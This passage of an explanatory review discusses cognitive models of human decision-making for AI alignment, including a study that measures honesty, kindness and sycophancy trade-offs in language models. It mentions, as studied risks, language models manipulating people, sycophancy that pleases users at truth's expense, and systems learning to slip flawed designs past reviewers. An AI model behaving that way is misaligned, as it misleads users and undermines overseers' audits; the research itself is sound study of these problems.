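The cheerful responder is happy to accept 40 per cent, but her preference doesn't settle whether the offer is acceptable, because that depends on the proposer's role. A negotiator hired to haggle may be entitled to make it, but an official dividing public money shouldn't give people less because they are cheerful. Role-based standards are difficult to use because people must agree on them, and their judgements about them can also depend on the wording of the question.

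A cognitive model would still have work to do under this view. An assistant has to understand its user before it can help her, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that structured models could supply well-calibrated estimates of her goals. They also outline a model of how people reach decisions:

1. **Evaluate.** Judge each option separately by each value, such as freedom and material security.
2. **Commensurate.** Combine these judgements into a ranking where possible, and leave options unranked where it isn't.
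3. **Decide.** Choose an action using whatever ranking results.

If the woman moves to the richer country, a simple utility model will infer that she values security more than freedom. The three-stage model can also represent that she never ranked the two and had to choose anyway. Language models could help by supplying the meanings of terms such as "helpful" and "honest". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that building good assistants may not require cognitive models.

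### The case for explicit models

The arguments against cognitive models also apply to most other ways of learning from people. A reward model can be biased, and a language model can manipulate people. An explicit cognitive model at least lets a developer find and change some of the assumptions behind such problems. If the model assumes that disgust raises loss aversion to 5 and a psychologist disagrees, she can test that number in an experiment and ask for a correction. She couldn't do this if the assumption were spread across billions of parameters.

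Simulated people also allow trial and error that would be wrong with real ones. A driving assistant can cause a thousand simulated crashes while it learns. But Kumar and Garrabrant raise the possibility that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". This is hardly a concern for a formula for accepting or rejecting offers, but it could become one if researchers keep making simulations more lifelike.

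Mineault and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. They would build systems from modules for functions such as perception, memory and decision-making, so that engineers could test each one separately. Older cognitive architectures also have modules, but experts have to write them by hand for narrow tasks. The roadmap replaces much of that work with three large models:

- **A behavioural model** predicts what a person or animal would do in a given task.
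- **A cognitive model** turns the task and the behaviour into a short program that could explain it, which researchers could run forward or in reverse.
- **An inference model** carries out the program's reasoning approximately, within a limited budget of time and computation.

Centaur is an early example of the first, and GeCCo resembles the second. Mineault and colleagues think the whole system could be built with current technology, but expect the data and computing to be expensive. They also want a new programming language for it, which they think would take as much engineering as PyTorch, one of the main tools for building neural networks.

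It is less clear how much safety the modules would provide. The proposed language would let a program call a large language model as a module. An engineer could see the model's inputs and outputs but could not easily tell why it produced those outputs. Testing each module separately can also miss problems that appear only when modules interact.

Some of the roadmap's motivation is now out of date. Mineault and colleagues recommend tasks where people do far better than machines, such as ARC, a set of visual puzzles that AI had not solved to human level in 2024. Language models that reason before answering have since scored highly on the first version of ARC, so high scores on it evidently don't require the roadmap's architecture. These results don't weaken the argument that engineers could inspect such an architecture.

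Others still want more input from brain science. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues that today's models aren't interpretable and don't learn the real consequences of their actions. The open questions in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) include how to build cognitively plausible models and how to use knowledge of human biases in alignment.

### Measuring a language model's trade-offs

A cognitive model can also help people to understand a system that someone has already trained. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It describes how someone might tell a friend that her cake is terrible:

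P(words) ∝ exp(α × [a × information + b × kindness + c × self-presentation])

Information is higher when the listener can infer the speaker's true opinion, and kindness is higher when the listener infers a more favorable one. Self-presentation measures how well the words convey the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The constant α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best words.

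In an invented example that leaves out self-presentation for simplicity, the cake deserves one star out of five. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80 per cent and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 30 per cent and 2.2 stars. Information is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives to one star, and kindness is the number of stars the listener expects. With α at 4, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2 says "terrible" rather than "not amazing" 91 per cent of the time. This falls to 49 per cent with equal weights and to 8 per cent with the weights reversed. Researchers can therefore infer the weights from a speaker's words.

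Murthy and colleagues gave language models short scenes about cakes, poems and presentations, along with the speaker's true opinion and eight possible replies. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a moderate amount of reasoning. They also followed two smaller open models through training with two sets of feedback and two training methods.

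Models that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), a little reasoning raised the projected mix by 0.23 and a moderate amount raised it by 0.21. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights on information and kindness in the expected directions, but much more than they do in people. In the original human study, the projected mix was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for those trying to be kind.

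Murthy and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of the truth. They expected a sycophantic model to project kindness and give a lot of weight to self-presentation, but little to being informative or actually kind. Models told to make someone feel good showed this pattern, most clearly when the models reasoned a little. The researchers suggest repeating the test on models trained to be sycophantic, which would be more convincing.

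In the open models, the largest changes happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method. Models still gave more weight to information after feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than after feedback that emphasised harmlessness. A developer could use such measurements to notice early if training is making a model less honest.

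The weights describe the models' choices and may not describe the process inside them. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, so the fit captures something, but random weights are an easy standard to beat. The test used multiple-choice answers, and Murthy and colleagues had technical difficulties when they tried to extend it to freely written ones. They also note that language models may have goals that the human model leaves out.

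### What would change each side's mind?

Recent statements on replacing people with simulations are mostly cautious. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) offers simulated users to support early design decisions, not to replace human studies. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) also suggests using them for quick feedback on a planned study, but warns that this feedback may be unrealistic too. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center report of 30 September 2026 titled "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really".

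*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a paper with Google employees among its authors and funding from Google, is subtitled "Your LLM-Simulated Experiment is an Observational Study". Observational studies can show that two things go together without showing that one causes the other. That would be a serious limitation for a developer who uses simulated people to predict the effect of a new design.

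*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proposes a standard that could satisfy both supporters and sceptics of simulation. Researchers may use simulated people freely to generate ideas, but plausible answers aren't enough to support conclusions about real people. For that, researchers need methods that measure and correct for the differences between simulated and real people. An opaque model can meet this standard even where an elegant psychological theory fails to.

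Testing whether a trained system serves people takes a different experiment from testing whether a cognitive model predicts them. A developer could train two systems with the same objective, one on a crude cognitive model and the other on an accurate one. People would use both, learn the full consequences and then say which they would choose again. If the accurate model improved only their first impressions of the system, its supporters should accept that accuracy isn't enough. If it also improved their informed judgements, critics would have less reason to object in that setting.

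Testing Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits requires cases where the flaws are already known. Researchers could compare how often flawed designs get past reviewers when the system has learned from a model of human judgement and when it hasn't. The reviewers should include people unlike those in the model's data, in case the system has learned to satisfy only one kind of reviewer.

Influence on preferences is harder to test, because people's views before and after the influence may conflict. One definition from Carroll and colleagues rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. If Bob agrees to piano lessons and is glad of them afterwards, most people would accept that the system helped him. If he objects beforehand and is grateful afterwards, predicting either view more accurately won't settle which one should count.
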